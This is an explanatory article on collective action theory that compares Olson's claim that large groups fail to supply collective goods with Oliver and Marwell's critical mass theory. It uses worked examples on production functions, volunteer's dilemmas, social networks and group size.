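Inequality lowers k. If ten of the thousand owners hold half the property, each of the ten gains $5,000 from the original $100,000 rebate, so any four of them can pay $3,750 each and still profit by $1,250. k falls from 151 to 4, although the campaign's cost and its total value to the group are unchanged. Inequality of this kind can never raise k, because the largest few members of an unequal group always have at least as big a share of the benefit as the same number of members in an equal group.

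With a low k, a few members could profit by paying, but they may still not pay. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the subgroup has a collective action problem of its own. Each of the ten large owners would rather be one of the six who pay nothing. The four who pay may also resent the other 996, but they cannot withhold the rebate from free riders without abandoning the campaign and losing their own profit.

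### A compiler that everyone could use

Oliver and Marwell's 1988 paper describes how a university's computer terminals are worth less to a buyer who has to share them with a larger department. It contrasts them with a nonrival good, a software compiler that Oliver and Marwell needed to run their simulations. The licence covered the whole computer, and they could either keep the compiler private or let everyone use it. Other people's use cost them nothing, so they made it public. They had the same reason to buy it whether the computer had ten other users or ten thousand.

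If everyone reasons this way about a nonrival good, group size does not affect any one member's decision, but a larger group contains more people who might decide to contribute. Oliver and Marwell therefore conclude that both the chance that the good is supplied and the total contribution rise with group size. They make an exception for goods so expensive that nobody in the group is willing or able to buy them, in which case size makes no difference.

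Oliver and Marwell attribute the difficulty to the cost of collective goods, not to the number of people who share them. In their 1993 book, quoted in *Review of The Logic of Collective Action*, they add that this cost is high "relative to individual resources and interests". This matters because, as Olson's own test shows, the same campaign can be too expensive for one owner and a good investment for another.

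The compiler is an easy case because its buyers needed it for their work and had no reason to think anyone else was about to buy it. A researcher who knew a colleague needed the same compiler might have waited for the colleague to buy it.

### The chance that someone will pay

Oliver and Marwell also consider a good that only an unusual member would buy. A university could pay a fairly large fee to connect its computer to BITNET, an early network linking institutions around the world. Oliver and Marwell assume the whole fee has to come from one user's funds. A user will pay it only if she has both a large grant and a strong interest in the connection, perhaps because she works with people abroad.

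Suppose one user in 100 fits this description and such users are scattered at random. The chance that a particular user is unwilling to pay is 0.99, so the chance that all n users are unwilling is 0.99ⁿ. The chance that at least one is willing is

1 – 0.99ⁿ

| Users on the computer | Expected number willing to pay | Chance that at least one is willing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
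| 1,000 | 10 | Nearly 100% |

Marwell had reasoned in much the same way in 1970 about why large universities had more student demonstrations.

Dividing the same thousand users in different ways shows the advantage of a large group. If they use a hundred computers with ten users each, about 96 of them will have a connection, and their universities' researchers will have paid nine or ten fees. If they use ten computers with a hundred users each, about 634 will have a connection, for about six fees. If they all use one computer, a single fee will almost certainly connect everyone.

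These figures assume that the fee stays the same and that the first willing user pays it. They measure the chance that a group gets any of the good, not how far it falls short of the best amount. A computer either has a connection or does not, so once someone has paid, there is nothing more to buy.

### Why a larger group may need fewer contributors

Most goods need more than one contributor. In Oliver and Marwell's best-known example, the users of a computer want to buy a $125 software package that all of them can use. The average user is willing to give $5. If every user is willing to give exactly $5, the purchase takes 25 contributors, however large the group is.

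Oliver and Marwell then let users differ in how much they would give, while keeping the average at $5. They work out how many people in each group would give each whole number of dollars, then add up the contributions, starting with the most generous, until they reach $125. They do this for a normal distribution, which is symmetrical around the average, and for a lognormal one, in which most people would give less than the average and a few would give far more.

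| Users | Contributors needed if all are equal | Normal distribution | Lognormal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16 | 7 |

In the lognormal group of 100, the most generous user would give $12. The group of 10,000 has eight users who would give between $18 and $22. Six of them can together supply $119, and a seventh contributor adds the last $6.

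The price stays at $125, but a larger group will probably have more people willing to give any particular amount, including very large amounts, so it can reach the price with fewer people. Hardin had already proved that a more unequal group has a smaller subgroup able to supply the good. Oliver and Marwell add that, in unequal groups, this subgroup also shrinks as the whole group grows. They call this a paradox and expect it to be even stronger where some members would give a hundred times the average, since one or two people might then pay for everyone.

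The example contains a mistake that exaggerates the effect of skew. Oliver and Marwell say that both distributions have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of $1. Their lognormal figures actually have a standard deviation of about $2.25, so that column has more spread as well as more skew. A lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of $1 would require 20, 16 and 14 contributors in the three groups, close to the results for the normal distribution. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of $2.25 would require 15, 12 and 10. Spread therefore explains all of the difference between their two columns in the smallest group and most of it in the others. The paradox still holds after the correction, because the number of contributors falls as the group grows in all four cases.

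Whether a larger group needs fewer contributors also depends on who joins. In their 2001 retrospective, *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, Oliver and Marwell state the condition that both groups must have "the same distributional properties". If 9,900 people who would give nothing joined the lognormal group of 100, the purchase would still take 15 contributors. The larger group needs fewer only if some new members would give more than some of the existing contributors.

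Small groups may also be too poor. Twenty users willing to give $5 each can raise only $100, so they cannot buy the package however well they organize. Ten thousand such users could raise $50,000, and the package costs a quarter of one per cent of that. Oliver and Marwell think this matters most for goods such as bridges, which are useless until someone has paid for a large minimum amount.

### When the cost rises with the group

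Few goods are perfectly nonrival. A licence might cost more for a larger computer, though not in proportion to the number of users. According to Oliver and Marwell, larger size is then more likely to help a group when the cost rises slowly with size, and when willingness to give is distributed more unequally, with a longer upper tail. Even a little inequality can make the larger group more successful if the cost rises only slightly, but if it rises steeply, the larger group will do worse unless its members are very unequal.

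Oliver and Marwell studied this in simulations but published no numbers, because they thought real cases varied too much for an example to be informative. Their software figures can still illustrate the point if we assume that the package costs 50% more each time the number of users rises tenfold.

| Users | Price | Contributors, normal distribution | Contributors, lognormal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
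| 100 | $125 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | $187.50 | 26 | 14 |
| 10,000 | $281.25 | 35 | 16 |

The few extra dollars that the most generous members of a larger group would give almost keep up with the price under the lognormal distribution, but not under the less unequal normal distribution. If the software were fully rival, so that ten times as many users made it ten times as expensive, the number of contributors would rise about tenfold under either distribution.

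### When inequality hurts

Inequality does not always help. Marwell, Oliver and Prahl (1988), in *Social Networks and Collective Action*, explain that its effect depends on whether the average member already has enough to act. Their example is a three-hour protest meeting for 100 employees. If each employee has two free hours, nobody can go. If 20 have four hours and the other 80 have an hour and a half, the average is still two hours, but 20 people can go. If all 100 have three free hours, everyone can go. If 20 have five hours and the other 80 have two and a half, the average is still three hours, but 80 people cannot go.

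A large contributor also needs both the desire and the means to give. If one employee in ten has plenty of time, one in ten cares intensely about the cause, and the two traits are unrelated, only one in 100 will have both. The number will be higher if people with time tend to care more than others, and lower if they tend to care less. Marwell and colleagues note that a group whose members differ greatly in both means and desire may have rich members who are indifferent and passionate members who are poor.

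The effect of unequal resources also depends on whether people can give part of what they have. Oliver and Marwell assume that they can, so a wealthy but lukewarm member gives a little. Some other theorists assume that each member must give everything or nothing, in which case the lukewarm member gives nothing, and they often find that unequal resources reduce collective action. In their 2001 retrospective, Oliver and Marwell accept this for movements that ask recruits to hand over all their possessions, but they think partial giving is much more common, as it surely is in lobbies and charities.

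### Waiting for someone else to pay

Oliver and Marwell assume that each person would give a "relatively fixed" amount, whatever the motive. Someone willing to give $22 towards the software therefore gives $22 even if other people could cover the bill. This assumption makes it easy to count contributors, but it leaves out a large part of the free rider problem. A member who would pay if nobody else did may hold back when somebody else might pay.

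The BITNET connection shows how much this matters. Suppose ten users are each willing to pay the whole fee, and each values the connection at twice the fee. They cannot talk to one another, and they all decide at the same time. Paying makes sense for a user if there is more than a 50% chance that nobody else will pay. If there is less than a 50% chance, she should wait. The only consistent outcome in which all ten behave alike is for each to pay with a probability, p, that makes this chance exactly 50%:

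(1 – p)⁹ = 0.5

This gives a p of about 7%, so the chance that at least one of the ten pays is 54%. A lone willing user would certainly have paid, and with two the chance that at least one paid would have been 75%. Game theorists call this situation a volunteer's dilemma.

The next table combines this behaviour with the chance that a group contains any willing users. It assumes the willing users know how many of them there are.

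| Users on the computer | Chance of a connection if any willing user pays | Chance if willing users wait for one another |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 56% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 54% |

When members wait, a thousand users no longer do better than a hundred, but both groups still do far better than ten users, who probably include no willing member.

The loss from waiting depends on the price. With any number of willing users, the chance that someone pays stays above one minus the fee divided by the connection's value to each user. If the fee is half that value, the chance stays above 50%. If the effort of a phone call is 1% of what the call is worth to the caller, the chance that someone calls stays above 99%. This supports Oliver and Marwell's observation that somebody nearly always reports a power cut, but it suggests that power cuts are a poor guide to expensive goods.

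Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study goods that need more than one contributor. In their model, members are identical, decide at the same time and cannot get a contribution back if too few people give. The number of contributors needed stays the same as the group grows. They prove that, in the best outcome where all members behave alike, a larger group is less likely to get the good and each member can expect a smaller net benefit. In some cases, nobody contributes once the group is large enough.

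Their model holds the cost fixed, as Oliver and Marwell's software example does, but reaches the opposite conclusion about size because every member wonders whether enough others will give. The model leaves out the inequality among members that Oliver and Marwell's argument depends on. Adding identical people to a group means more people to wait for, but no one who is unusually willing to contribute.

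In a footnote, Marwell and colleagues admit that they ignore the possibility that someone else will provide the good. They say that including it would require information about what each member expects the others to do. They argue that the problem is less serious when people organize, because the most likely contributors will probably all be part of the agreement.

They have in mind an all-or-none contract, in which members promise to give only if the promises add up to enough. In one of their examples, a social worker named Fred Jones asks a policewoman to spend five hours on a campaign if he can guarantee fifty hours in total. She no longer risks wasting her time on a campaign that fails for lack of support. Such a contract could also unite four of the ten large property owners. If Jones asks exactly four and will cancel the campaign if one refuses, each has to choose between a profit of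 $1,250 and no rebate. But an owner who expects him to then ask one of the other six can still refuse and hope to get the rebate without contributing.

### How the large contributors find one another

A contract also requires the right people to meet. Seven people among 10,000 may be able to buy the software, but they may not know about each other. Olson thought friendship, social pressure and bargaining worked best in groups of moderate size, which seems to give small groups an advantage.

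Oliver and Marwell reply that Olson should look at the possible contributors rather than everyone who would benefit, because only the possible contributors need to know and influence one another. If a larger group needs fewer contributors, there are fewer people to coordinate. They therefore expect a few people from a large group to be easier and cheaper to organize than many people from a small one.

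Oliver and Marwell concede that this would rarely work if social ties were random. In a large city, the five people who would each give $1 million to a geology museum would probably never meet, and the ten who would each spend six months organizing a campaign to freeze nuclear weapons probably wouldn't either. But very rich people tend to know one another, and political activists go to the same events. The residents whom a new expressway would harm most live near one another, in its path. Oliver and Marwell accept that some interests are scattered at random, and they think collective action on those is very unlikely.

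In the software example, a larger group is an advantage only if the organizer can pick out the largest contributors. Only eight of the 10,000 lognormal users would give $18 or more, so an organizer who approached people at random would have to ask about 1,250 of them to find one. If she instead accepted whatever each person offered, an average of $5, she would need to ask about 25 people in a group of any size. A larger group therefore has no advantage if she knows nothing about its members, but it has no disadvantage either, as long as asking each person costs the same.

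Marwell and colleagues assume that organizers know exactly how much everyone wants the good and how much each person can give, although they can approach only people they already have some connection to. Organizers therefore know the answer before they ask, and no organizing drive ever fails. The simulations of social networks depend heavily on this ability to choose the best contributors. Real organizers have to spend time finding out who cares and who is able to give. That probably takes longer in a city than in an office, and Olson would count it as part of the cost of organization.

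A larger group has more people who might become organizers. *The paradox of group size* (1993), a chapter in Marwell and Oliver's book, uses the example of city employees who want an exemption from a rule. The chapter argues that Olson would expect a small group of employees to have a better chance of winning it than a large one. In the version that Marwell and colleagues studied, the rule requires employees to live in the city, and 400 of them live outside it. If each has an independent 1% chance of being able to organize a successful campaign, the chance that at least one can is more than 98%. If each has only a 0.2% chance, it is still slightly above 50%.

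This is the same calculation as in the BITNET example, with organizers in place of buyers, and it has the same weakness. Several employees may be able to organize the campaign, and each may leave the work to another. Marwell and colleagues observe that many people will not organize if they know someone else is doing it, which prevents wasted effort once one person has started but does not determine who starts.

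### What remains of Olson's argument

Oliver and Marwell agree with Olson that thousands of isolated people will not each make a small contribution that has no noticeable effect, even if everyone would gain from the total. If all members of a group have equally small interests and resources, Oliver and Marwell expect little collective action whatever the group's size. In their 2001 retrospective, they say they never disputed this. They disagreed with Olson's further claim that large groups would generally be ones in which nobody could make a noticeable difference.

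Their disagreement with Olson is therefore about how often large groups contain members with unusually large interests and resources who can also reach one another. Oliver and Marwell think the rich often get what they want because they are rich, and that their small number matters little. The same reasoning helps explain how a few very active people can start a mass movement. They can also draw in everyone else, for example by paying for a mailing that asks thousands of supporters for small sums, or by organizing a march that others need only attend. A larger group gives them more supporters to reach.

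In the 2001 retrospective, Oliver and Marwell complain that their argument about group size was among their most cited and most misunderstood. Many readers took a critical mass to be a tipping point, after which everybody joins in. In the software example, the critical mass is the people who pay, and the rest of the group can free ride indefinitely.

A few large contributors may also supply much less of a good than the group would want. The software package example doesn't show this, because nobody wants a second copy, but many political causes can use almost any amount of money. In *The Back of the Invisible Hand*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book, Hardin estimated that American environmentalists spent less on their cause each year than 25,000 two-pack-a-day smokers spent on cigarettes, although surveys showed that a large share of the public was strongly committed to it. He thought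 this small sum had achieved a great deal, and that politicians also had reason to court voters who cared about the environment. But he thought it was tiny compared with what success would have been worth to the people who cared about the cause, as Olson would have expected.

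## Oliver and Marwell on how one contribution affects the next

In the software example, each user gives a fixed amount whatever the others do. In practice, one person's gift can raise or lower the value of the next. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) built their theory around this effect in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*. Most earlier models had people decide separately, but in theirs, members take turns, know how much the group has already given, and contribute if they would gain on balance at that point.

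### Production functions

A production function is the relation between total contributions and the amount of the good they produce. For a good that a group either gets or doesn't, it gives the chance of success. Suppose a contribution costs *k*, raises the chance of success by ΔP, and the good is worth V to a member. The member contributes if

V × ΔP > k

ΔP depends on how much others have already given. Oliver and colleagues illustrate this with residents who phone city hall about a pothole. City hall responds quickly to a middle-class neighbourhood but ignores a poor one until many people have called. The table uses their invented probabilities of a repair and assumes each call costs the caller $1 in time.

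| Neighbourhood | Calls | Chance of repair after them | Average increase per call (percentage points) | Repair must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-class | 1st | 40% | 40 | $2.50 |
| Middle-class | 2nd | 70% | 30 | $3.33 |
| Middle-class | 3rd | 80% | 10 | $10 |
| Middle-class | 4th | 85% | 5 | $20 |
| Middle-class | 5th | 88% | 3 | $33 |
| Middle-class | 6th | 90% | 2 | $50 |
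| Poor | 1st to 20th | 1% | 0.05 | $2,000 |
| Poor | 21st to 40th | 10% | 0.45 | $222 |
| Poor | 41st to 60th | 90% | 4 | $25 |

The middle-class neighbourhood has a decelerating production function, in which each contribution adds less than the one before, while the poor neighbourhood has an accelerating one, in which each contribution adds more. With a step function, contributions provide none of the good until they reach a certain total, and then provide all of it, as with the $125 software package. With a linear function, every contribution adds the same amount, so nobody's decision depends on anyone else's. Economists usually assume an S-shaped curve, which accelerates at first and decelerates later.

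### When early contributions achieve the most

Deceleration makes collective action easy to start and hard to finish. If 100 middle-class residents each value the repair at $15, three will call and the other 97 will free ride. A fourth call would be worth $75 to the neighbourhood but only 75 cents to the caller. As with the street lamps, adding more such residents would widen the shortfall without changing the number of calls.

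The order in which people contribute also matters. Suppose six residents value the repair at $3, $4, $12, $25, $40 and $60, and each can call once. If they decide in order from least to most interested, all six call and the chance of repair reaches 90%. In the opposite order, only the three most interested residents call, and the chance reaches 80%. The other three don't call because a fourth call is worth making only to someone who values the repair at more than $20, and they value it at $12 or less.

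In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, having the most interested people go first reduced total contributions by as much as 20% to 30%. But these are also the people most likely to go first. For example, a university department's heaviest computer users tend to buy the basic software that everyone needs, which leaves them less money for the specialized programs that only they would buy. Their colleagues then spend their own grants on something else. A donor can avoid this problem by promising to match small gifts, because the less interested people then have to give first.

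The order stops mattering if the first contributions achieve nearly everything. Oliver and colleagues imagine 1,000 homeowners whose property would lose an average of $20,000 in value if the local school closed. The first $10,000 spent on a lawyer gives them a 90% chance of saving the school, and the next $10,000 raises it to only 92%. With the spread of losses they assume, about 630 homeowners have enough at stake to help pay the first $10,000, and none has enough to help pay the second. If each of the 630 has $2,000 to give, they could raise $1.26 million, far more than the $10,000 needed.

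Each of them may then wait for someone else to pay, as with the BITNET connection. Oliver and colleagues expect that one of the people who want the good most will usually pay. They have also seen people take turns at such jobs, including serving on the board of a neighbourhood association. They offer this as an observation and do not test it.

Heterogeneity, meaning differences in how much members want the good and how much they can give, has mixed effects under deceleration. Differences in interest matter a great deal because only strongly interested people will make the later contributions. Differences in resources did not change the average total in the simulations, but total contributions were two to three times larger when the members with the most resources also wanted the good most.

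### When early contributions achieve almost nothing

Now suppose that 60 residents of the poor neighbourhood each value the repair at $30. Each of the first 20 calls costs $1 but brings the caller an expected benefit of only 1.5 cents on average, so nobody calls. Yet if all 60 called, each would spend $1 for a 90% chance of a $30 benefit. Once 40 people had called, it would be worthwhile for each of the remaining 20 to call. The first 40 calls are a start-up cost that no ordinary resident has a reason to pay, and adding more residents like them doesn't help, because they would have no reason to pay it either.

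The group needs a critical mass of people willing to make the early contributions, which achieve little. Differences in resources therefore matter much more under acceleration, because someone who can give a lot can get past this stage alone. For example, if the city counts repeated calls from the same person, one person can make all the early calls.

| Calls one resident has time to make | Chance of repair | Repair must be worth more than |
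|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | $2,000 |
| 40 | 10% | $400 |
| 60 | 90% | $67 |

A shopkeeper with time for 60 calls will make them if the repair is worth $70 to him, but a neighbour with time for only 20 will not call even if the repair is worth $1,500 to her. A larger neighbourhood has an advantage if it is more likely to include someone like the shopkeeper.

People may also pay the start-up cost because they expect others to follow. In the school example, a homeowner named Jones has $30,000 at stake and $10,000 to give. If the production function is accelerating, his $10,000 might raise the chance of success by only 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to him. But if his gift leads others to give the remaining $90,000 needed to save the school, he comes out $20,000 ahead. This reasoning fails when the function is decelerating, because an early gift makes others less willing to give.

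An all-or-none contract achieves the same thing more reliably. Without one, Jones would need more than $641,000 at stake to justify giving $10,000, but if the contract commits the whole $100,000, he needs only a little over $10,000. Oliver and colleagues therefore think contracts, and customs that work like them, matter most when the production function is accelerating.

If the production function is S-shaped, the most interested members contribute first, less interested members join once each contribution achieves more, and contributions stop when returns fall. By then the most interested members have given all they can, so the total usually stays well below the maximum.

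Oliver and colleagues believe that most opportunities for collective action have large start-up costs, while most actual contributions go to goods with decelerating production functions. They do not count cases of either kind. If they are right, a study of existing campaigns would miss most failures of collective action, because the failed campaigns never began.

### Three games from one good

In *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, Heckathorn (1996) showed that changing the production function can change the game people are playing. Suppose each of two neighbours can contribute $6, and the good is worth $10 to each if both contribute. The table shows one neighbour's net gain.

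| Worth of the good to each if only one pays | Both pay | Only the other pays | Only this neighbour pays | Neither pays | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 (linear) | $4 | $5 | –$1 | $0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| $2 (accelerating) | $4 | $2 | –$4 | $0 | Assurance game |
| $8 (decelerating) | $4 | $8 | $2 | $0 | Chicken |

The first row is the familiar prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, each neighbour is willing to contribute if confident that the other will. Hume's two neighbours with the meadow are in this position. In chicken, each would contribute rather than go without, but hopes the other will contribute first. Hardin had treated collective action as a prisoner's dilemma, but Heckathorn's analysis shows that this is only one possibility.

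### Networks and the choice of whom to ask

Marwell and colleagues studied how an organizer's contacts affect the chance of forming an all-or-none contract. They used a slightly accelerating production function, in which half of the resources needed to guarantee success gave about a 44% chance of it. They generated 2,794 groups of 400 people by computer, and the average member had 6% of the resources needed to guarantee success.

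The groups differed in density, measured by how many people a typical member could ask, which ranged from one to ten. They also differed in centralization, or how concentrated the contacts were in a few well-connected members, in the cost of recruiting each person, and in how much members' interests and resources varied. For each group, the program found the best contract that any of the 400 members could organize. Marwell and colleagues compared the results with simpler cases they could calculate without a simulation.

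| How members differ | No contributions | Partial success | Certain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differences | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Only in number of contacts | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| In contacts, interests and resources | 50% | 31% | 19% |

Centralization helped because a group needs only one good organizer. When members have equal resources, an organizer needs 17 recruits to be certain of success, but a typical member in these groups had at most ten contacts. Concentrating contacts in a few people gave some groups an organizer who could reach enough recruits. The result depends partly on how few contacts members had, and Marwell and colleagues accept that centralization might not help if the average member already knew enough people.

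They had not expected centralization to help so consistently, and they traced the result to selectivity, an organizer's ability to ask only the people who will give most. Suppose an organizer has ten contacts who would give $100 in total, but she can afford to ask only two. If each would give $10, she raises $20. If two would give $38 each and the other eight $3 each, she raises $76. If she knew only a random five of the ten, she would have a 2 in 9 chance of knowing both large givers. A large network is therefore useful even to an organizer who asks very few people.

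Selectivity also makes recruitment costs matter less. When members were alike, raising the cost of each recruit by 0.1% of the amount needed for certain success reduced total contributions by about 10% of that amount. In the groups with the most unequal resources, the reduction was only about 3%. Higher density also helped, with each extra contact for the typical member raising contributions by about 8% of the amount needed.

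Selectivity depends on organizers knowing in advance what everyone will give. In later work that Oliver and Marwell summarize, organizers must spend part of their budget finding out who will give most. This information is more valuable when members differ more, but beyond some point the money is better spent on recruiting. According to *Critical Mass Theory*, Oliver's annotated list of the papers, a 1991 study found that a campaign obtains nothing unless it recruits enough people with enough interest and resources.

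The sociologist Mark Granovetter had argued that weak ties, such as those between acquaintances, help collective action by connecting separate circles of friends. Marwell and colleagues think it matters more that ties are concentrated in one person, such as a parish priest who knows everybody. They left out indirect ties, so their simulations could not show what happens when a request passes from friend to friend. In a later paper also called *Social Networks and Collective Action*, David Siegel found that a network's effect depends on its structure and on members' motives, and that extra ties sometimes do harm.

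### Learning, pressure and influence

Michael Macy modeled members who repeat whatever has worked for them instead of calculating future benefits. As Oliver explains, people in his model who are unhappy with their situation sometimes try contributing. If the good has high jointness of supply, enough of them will eventually contribute at the same time to get past the start-up stage. The group then splits into permanent contributors and permanent free riders. The contributors do worse than the free riders but better than before, so they carry on. A group can therefore get past the start-up stage by luck, without a contract or a rich member.

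Oliver and Marwell consider Macy's use of chance a major advance. But Macy did not compare members who learn with members who calculate when both face the same production function, so Oliver and Marwell could not tell how much difference learning made.

Heckathorn's earlier work examined groups whose members pressure one another, for instance because an outside authority will punish everyone if anyone disobeys. Members may enforce obedience or jointly resist the authority. Some practise "hypocritical compliance", pressing others to contribute while giving nothing themselves. Heckathorn also helped design an AIDS-prevention programme that used peer pressure to discourage needle sharing.

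He found that when average interest is low, some variation in interest increases cooperation, with or without peer pressure. Beyond a certain point, more variation still helps groups that rely on voluntary giving, but it reduces cooperation in groups that use pressure. The reduction is drastic when opponents of contributing can apply pressure too. This limits the idea that a few enthusiasts make collective action easier, because a divided group may use its influence against them.

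Kim and Bearman's *The Structure and Dynamics of Movement Participation* (1997) presents a model in which members' interest in the good can change. People become more interested when they know more interested people who contribute, and less interested when they know less interested people who do not. In the model, collective action occurs only if the people with the most interest also tend to hold central positions in the network. Oliver and Marwell find the model interesting but say that it misrepresents their theory, for example by placing order effects under acceleration instead of deceleration.

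Roger Gould suggested that people match others' gifts out of fairness. In his model, each member gives some fraction of the average that the others gave in the previous round. Suppose one of 11 members gives $10 every round, and the rest each give 90% of that average. They start at 90 cents each and settle at about $4.74, adding about $47 a round. In a group of 101, the others settle at about 83 cents each but add about $83 a round. The larger group again gives less on average but more in total.

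Gould also found that extra ties can reduce giving if the first contributor is already at the centre of the network. The extra ties mostly connect people to others who started by giving nothing, which lowers the average they try to match.

### What Oliver and Marwell still defended in 2001

Two empirical studies posed harder problems for the theory. Susanne Lohmann used data on the Leipzig protests of 1989–91 to argue that protest grows when moderates join early, and that extremists matter less than Oliver and Marwell had suggested. In an experiment by Thorn and Connolly, people could pay to add information to a shared database. Group size had no effect on contributions, and people contributed less when some benefited more than others. Oliver and Marwell pointed out that this experiment used a linear production function, so it did not test what happens when one contribution makes the next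 more worthwhile. They had no such answer to Lohmann, and called for more comparisons between models and data on protests.

In their 2001 retrospective, Oliver and Marwell stood by the distinction between accelerating and decelerating cases and by the claim that a small number of people usually start collective action. They were less sure how those people persuade others to join. Their all-or-none contracts had received little empirical support, and the evidence seemed to favour less formal processes, in which people signal their willingness to act or consider how their actions will influence others. They also thought that models with some randomness fitted behaviour better than their own fixed rules.

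Centola (2013), in *Homophily, networks, and critical mass*, revisited how a critical mass forms. He objected that Kim and Bearman had avoided the problem of large groups, because people in their model consider only the benefits shared among their immediate contacts. In Centola's model, the good serves the whole population, but people first form small local coalitions and act only if every member is willing. A coalition of the right size can achieve enough to make contributing worthwhile for its members, which then encourages others to join.

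Centola found that homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, helps such coalitions form by bringing interested people together, while weak ties to distant acquaintances can prevent this. Marwell and colleagues had found that one well-connected organizer helps most, but they allowed members' contributions to vary widely in size, whereas Centola gave every member the same amount to contribute. His result therefore applies better to strikes and demonstrations, which need many participants, and their result applies better to campaigns that a few large contributors can pay for.

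## What each side holds fixed when the group grows

Olson and his critics mostly assume that members weigh the cost of contributing against the benefit. They disagree about size largely because they picture a larger group differently. Hardin pointed out that nobody can make a group larger while keeping everything else constant. In *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*, Taylor (1987) therefore calls Olson's claim that each member's net benefit falls with size "undecidable" until we know what kind of good is involved and what stays the same.

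### Removing group size from Olson's test

By Olson's test, a member will buy the good alone if F_i > C/V_g. Since F_i is V_i/V_g, the test is the same as

V_i/V_g > C/V_g

and multiplying both sides by V_g leaves

V_i > C

A member's decision no longer depends on the number of members or the group's total gain, only on what the good is worth to him and what it costs.

Olson knew this. He gives the same steps and says in a footnote that he could have made his point from the individual's costs and benefits alone. He kept the group's gain in the test because he wanted to study how group size affects the chance that the good is supplied. But stating the test in shares makes size look more important than it is. With n equal members, F_i is 1/n, which always falls as people join. If the newcomers also gain from the good, V_g rises and C/V_g falls too, so a member's decision may not change.

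Olson writes that members' shares shrink as numbers rise, "other things equal". But if members are equal, the group's gain is n times each member's gain (V_g = nV_i). When n rises, either the group's gain stays the same and each member's falls, or each member's gain stays the same and the group's rises. His conclusion that large groups are less likely to be privileged therefore also requires that members' gains shrink or the cost rises as the group grows, and neither has to happen. Taylor notes that a member's gain can even increase with numbers, at least for a while, because some people prefer a half-full beach to an empty one.

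### The rebate campaign in three versions

Suppose five equal owners each stand to gain $20,000 from a campaign that costs $15,000. An owner who pays for everything comes out $5,000 ahead, so the group is privileged. The table shows three ways the group could grow to 1,000 owners.

| What happens as the group grows | Gain to each owner | Gain to the group | Cost | F_i | C/V_g | Result for an owner who pays alone |
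|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners divide a fixed $100,000 | $100 | $100,000 | $15,000 | 0.1% | 15% | –$14,900 |
| Each gains $20,000 and the cost stays at $15,000 | $20,000 | $20 million | $15,000 | 0.1% | 0.075% | +$5,000 |
| Each gains $20,000 and the cost is $3,000 per owner | $20,000 | $20 million | $3 million | 0.1% | 15% | –$2.98 million |

The group stays privileged only when both the cost and each owner's gain stay fixed. If the owners divide a fixed gain, or if the cost rises by $3,000 with each owner, the group stops being privileged at seven owners. F_i is 0.1% in every row, so we cannot tell from a small share alone whether anyone will pay.

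Many goods fall between these versions. If each owner beyond the fifth added $1 to the cost, a group of 1,000 would still be privileged, because the campaign would cost $15,995. At 5,005 owners the cost would reach $20,000, and nobody would gain by paying alone. An almost perfectly nonrival good can therefore fit the second row when the group is the size of a town and the third row when it is the size of a country.

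Even a privileged group may fail to provide the good. Taylor thinks Olson is perhaps right to presume success only when exactly one member is willing to pay, since two or more may each wait for another to pay. In the second row, every owner is willing. If they all decide at once, without talking and in the same way, the chance that at least one pays falls only slightly as the group grows, from about 30% with five owners to about 25% with 1,000.

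The first row fits Olson's account of business lobbies. Someone asking why an industry of five firms lobbies better than an industry of a thousand is usually comparing industries of similar total value, so each of the thousand firms has less at stake. The second row fits the question of whether a civil rights movement becomes weaker as more people stand to benefit, because a newcomer does not make equal treatment worth less to anyone else.

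The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of car exhaust is closer to the third row. One driver who pays for a cleaner car hardly improves the air he breathes. This is because other people's cars are still dirty, not because other people breathe the air too, and cleaning all the cars costs more when there are more of them. Taylor would count a rising cost as an effect of size only if it is unavoidable. The cost of cleaning every car is unavoidable, but the cost of campaigning for an emissions law may not be.

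### Is the thesis true by definition?

If "large" just means latent, it is not surprising that large groups fail. A group of a thousand that succeeded without selective incentives would not count against the theory, because it would be classified as privileged or intermediate. The theory is about numbers only if it includes the claim that groups with many members are usually latent.

In footnote 68 of his book, Olson refuses to call every group that supplies itself with a collective good "small", because this part of the theory would then be "tautologous and thus incapable of refutation". He relies instead on his hypothesis that large groups want expensive goods.

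The second row of the table is the exception he concedes there, a cheap good whose cost stays the same as millions of people join. He says the total benefit in such a case might exceed the cost a thousandfold or a millionfold, but he calls the case empirically trivial and says it is not easy to think of real examples.

A large number of people is enough to meet that description, extraordinary as it sounds. With five owners, the rebate is worth about seven times what the campaign costs. With the 1,000 owners in the second row, it is worth 1,333 times the cost, although no owner gains any more than before. The description is also hard to reconcile with Olson's earlier footnote, where he says that most of the goods he studies have a large measure of jointness. If they do, cases close to the second row should not be so hard to find. Large groups must fail to supply these goods because the cost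 exceeds what any one member gains, and that can be just as true of a small group.

Oliver and Marwell conclude that the argument about size is "either tautological or wrong". They think goods with a fixed cost to contributors, such as new laws, are common. They add that Olson's main example, firms restricting output to raise prices, is hardly the kind of collective action that interests sociologists and political scientists.

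Their verdict leaves out the possibility that the claim is true of some goods and false of others. Their own analysis supports this possibility, since they accept Olson's logic for rival goods. In *Providing for the Common Good*, a review of Marwell and Oliver's book, Cook and Karp quote a similar conclusion from the sociologist Lars Udehn, who found no single relation between group size and collective action.

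The two sides also disagree less than the word "wrong" suggests. Oliver and Marwell describe goods too expensive for any member of the group to buy as an extreme but common case, and Olson expects this case to be normal for large groups. Neither side counts how often it occurs, so "trivial" and "common" are both impressions.

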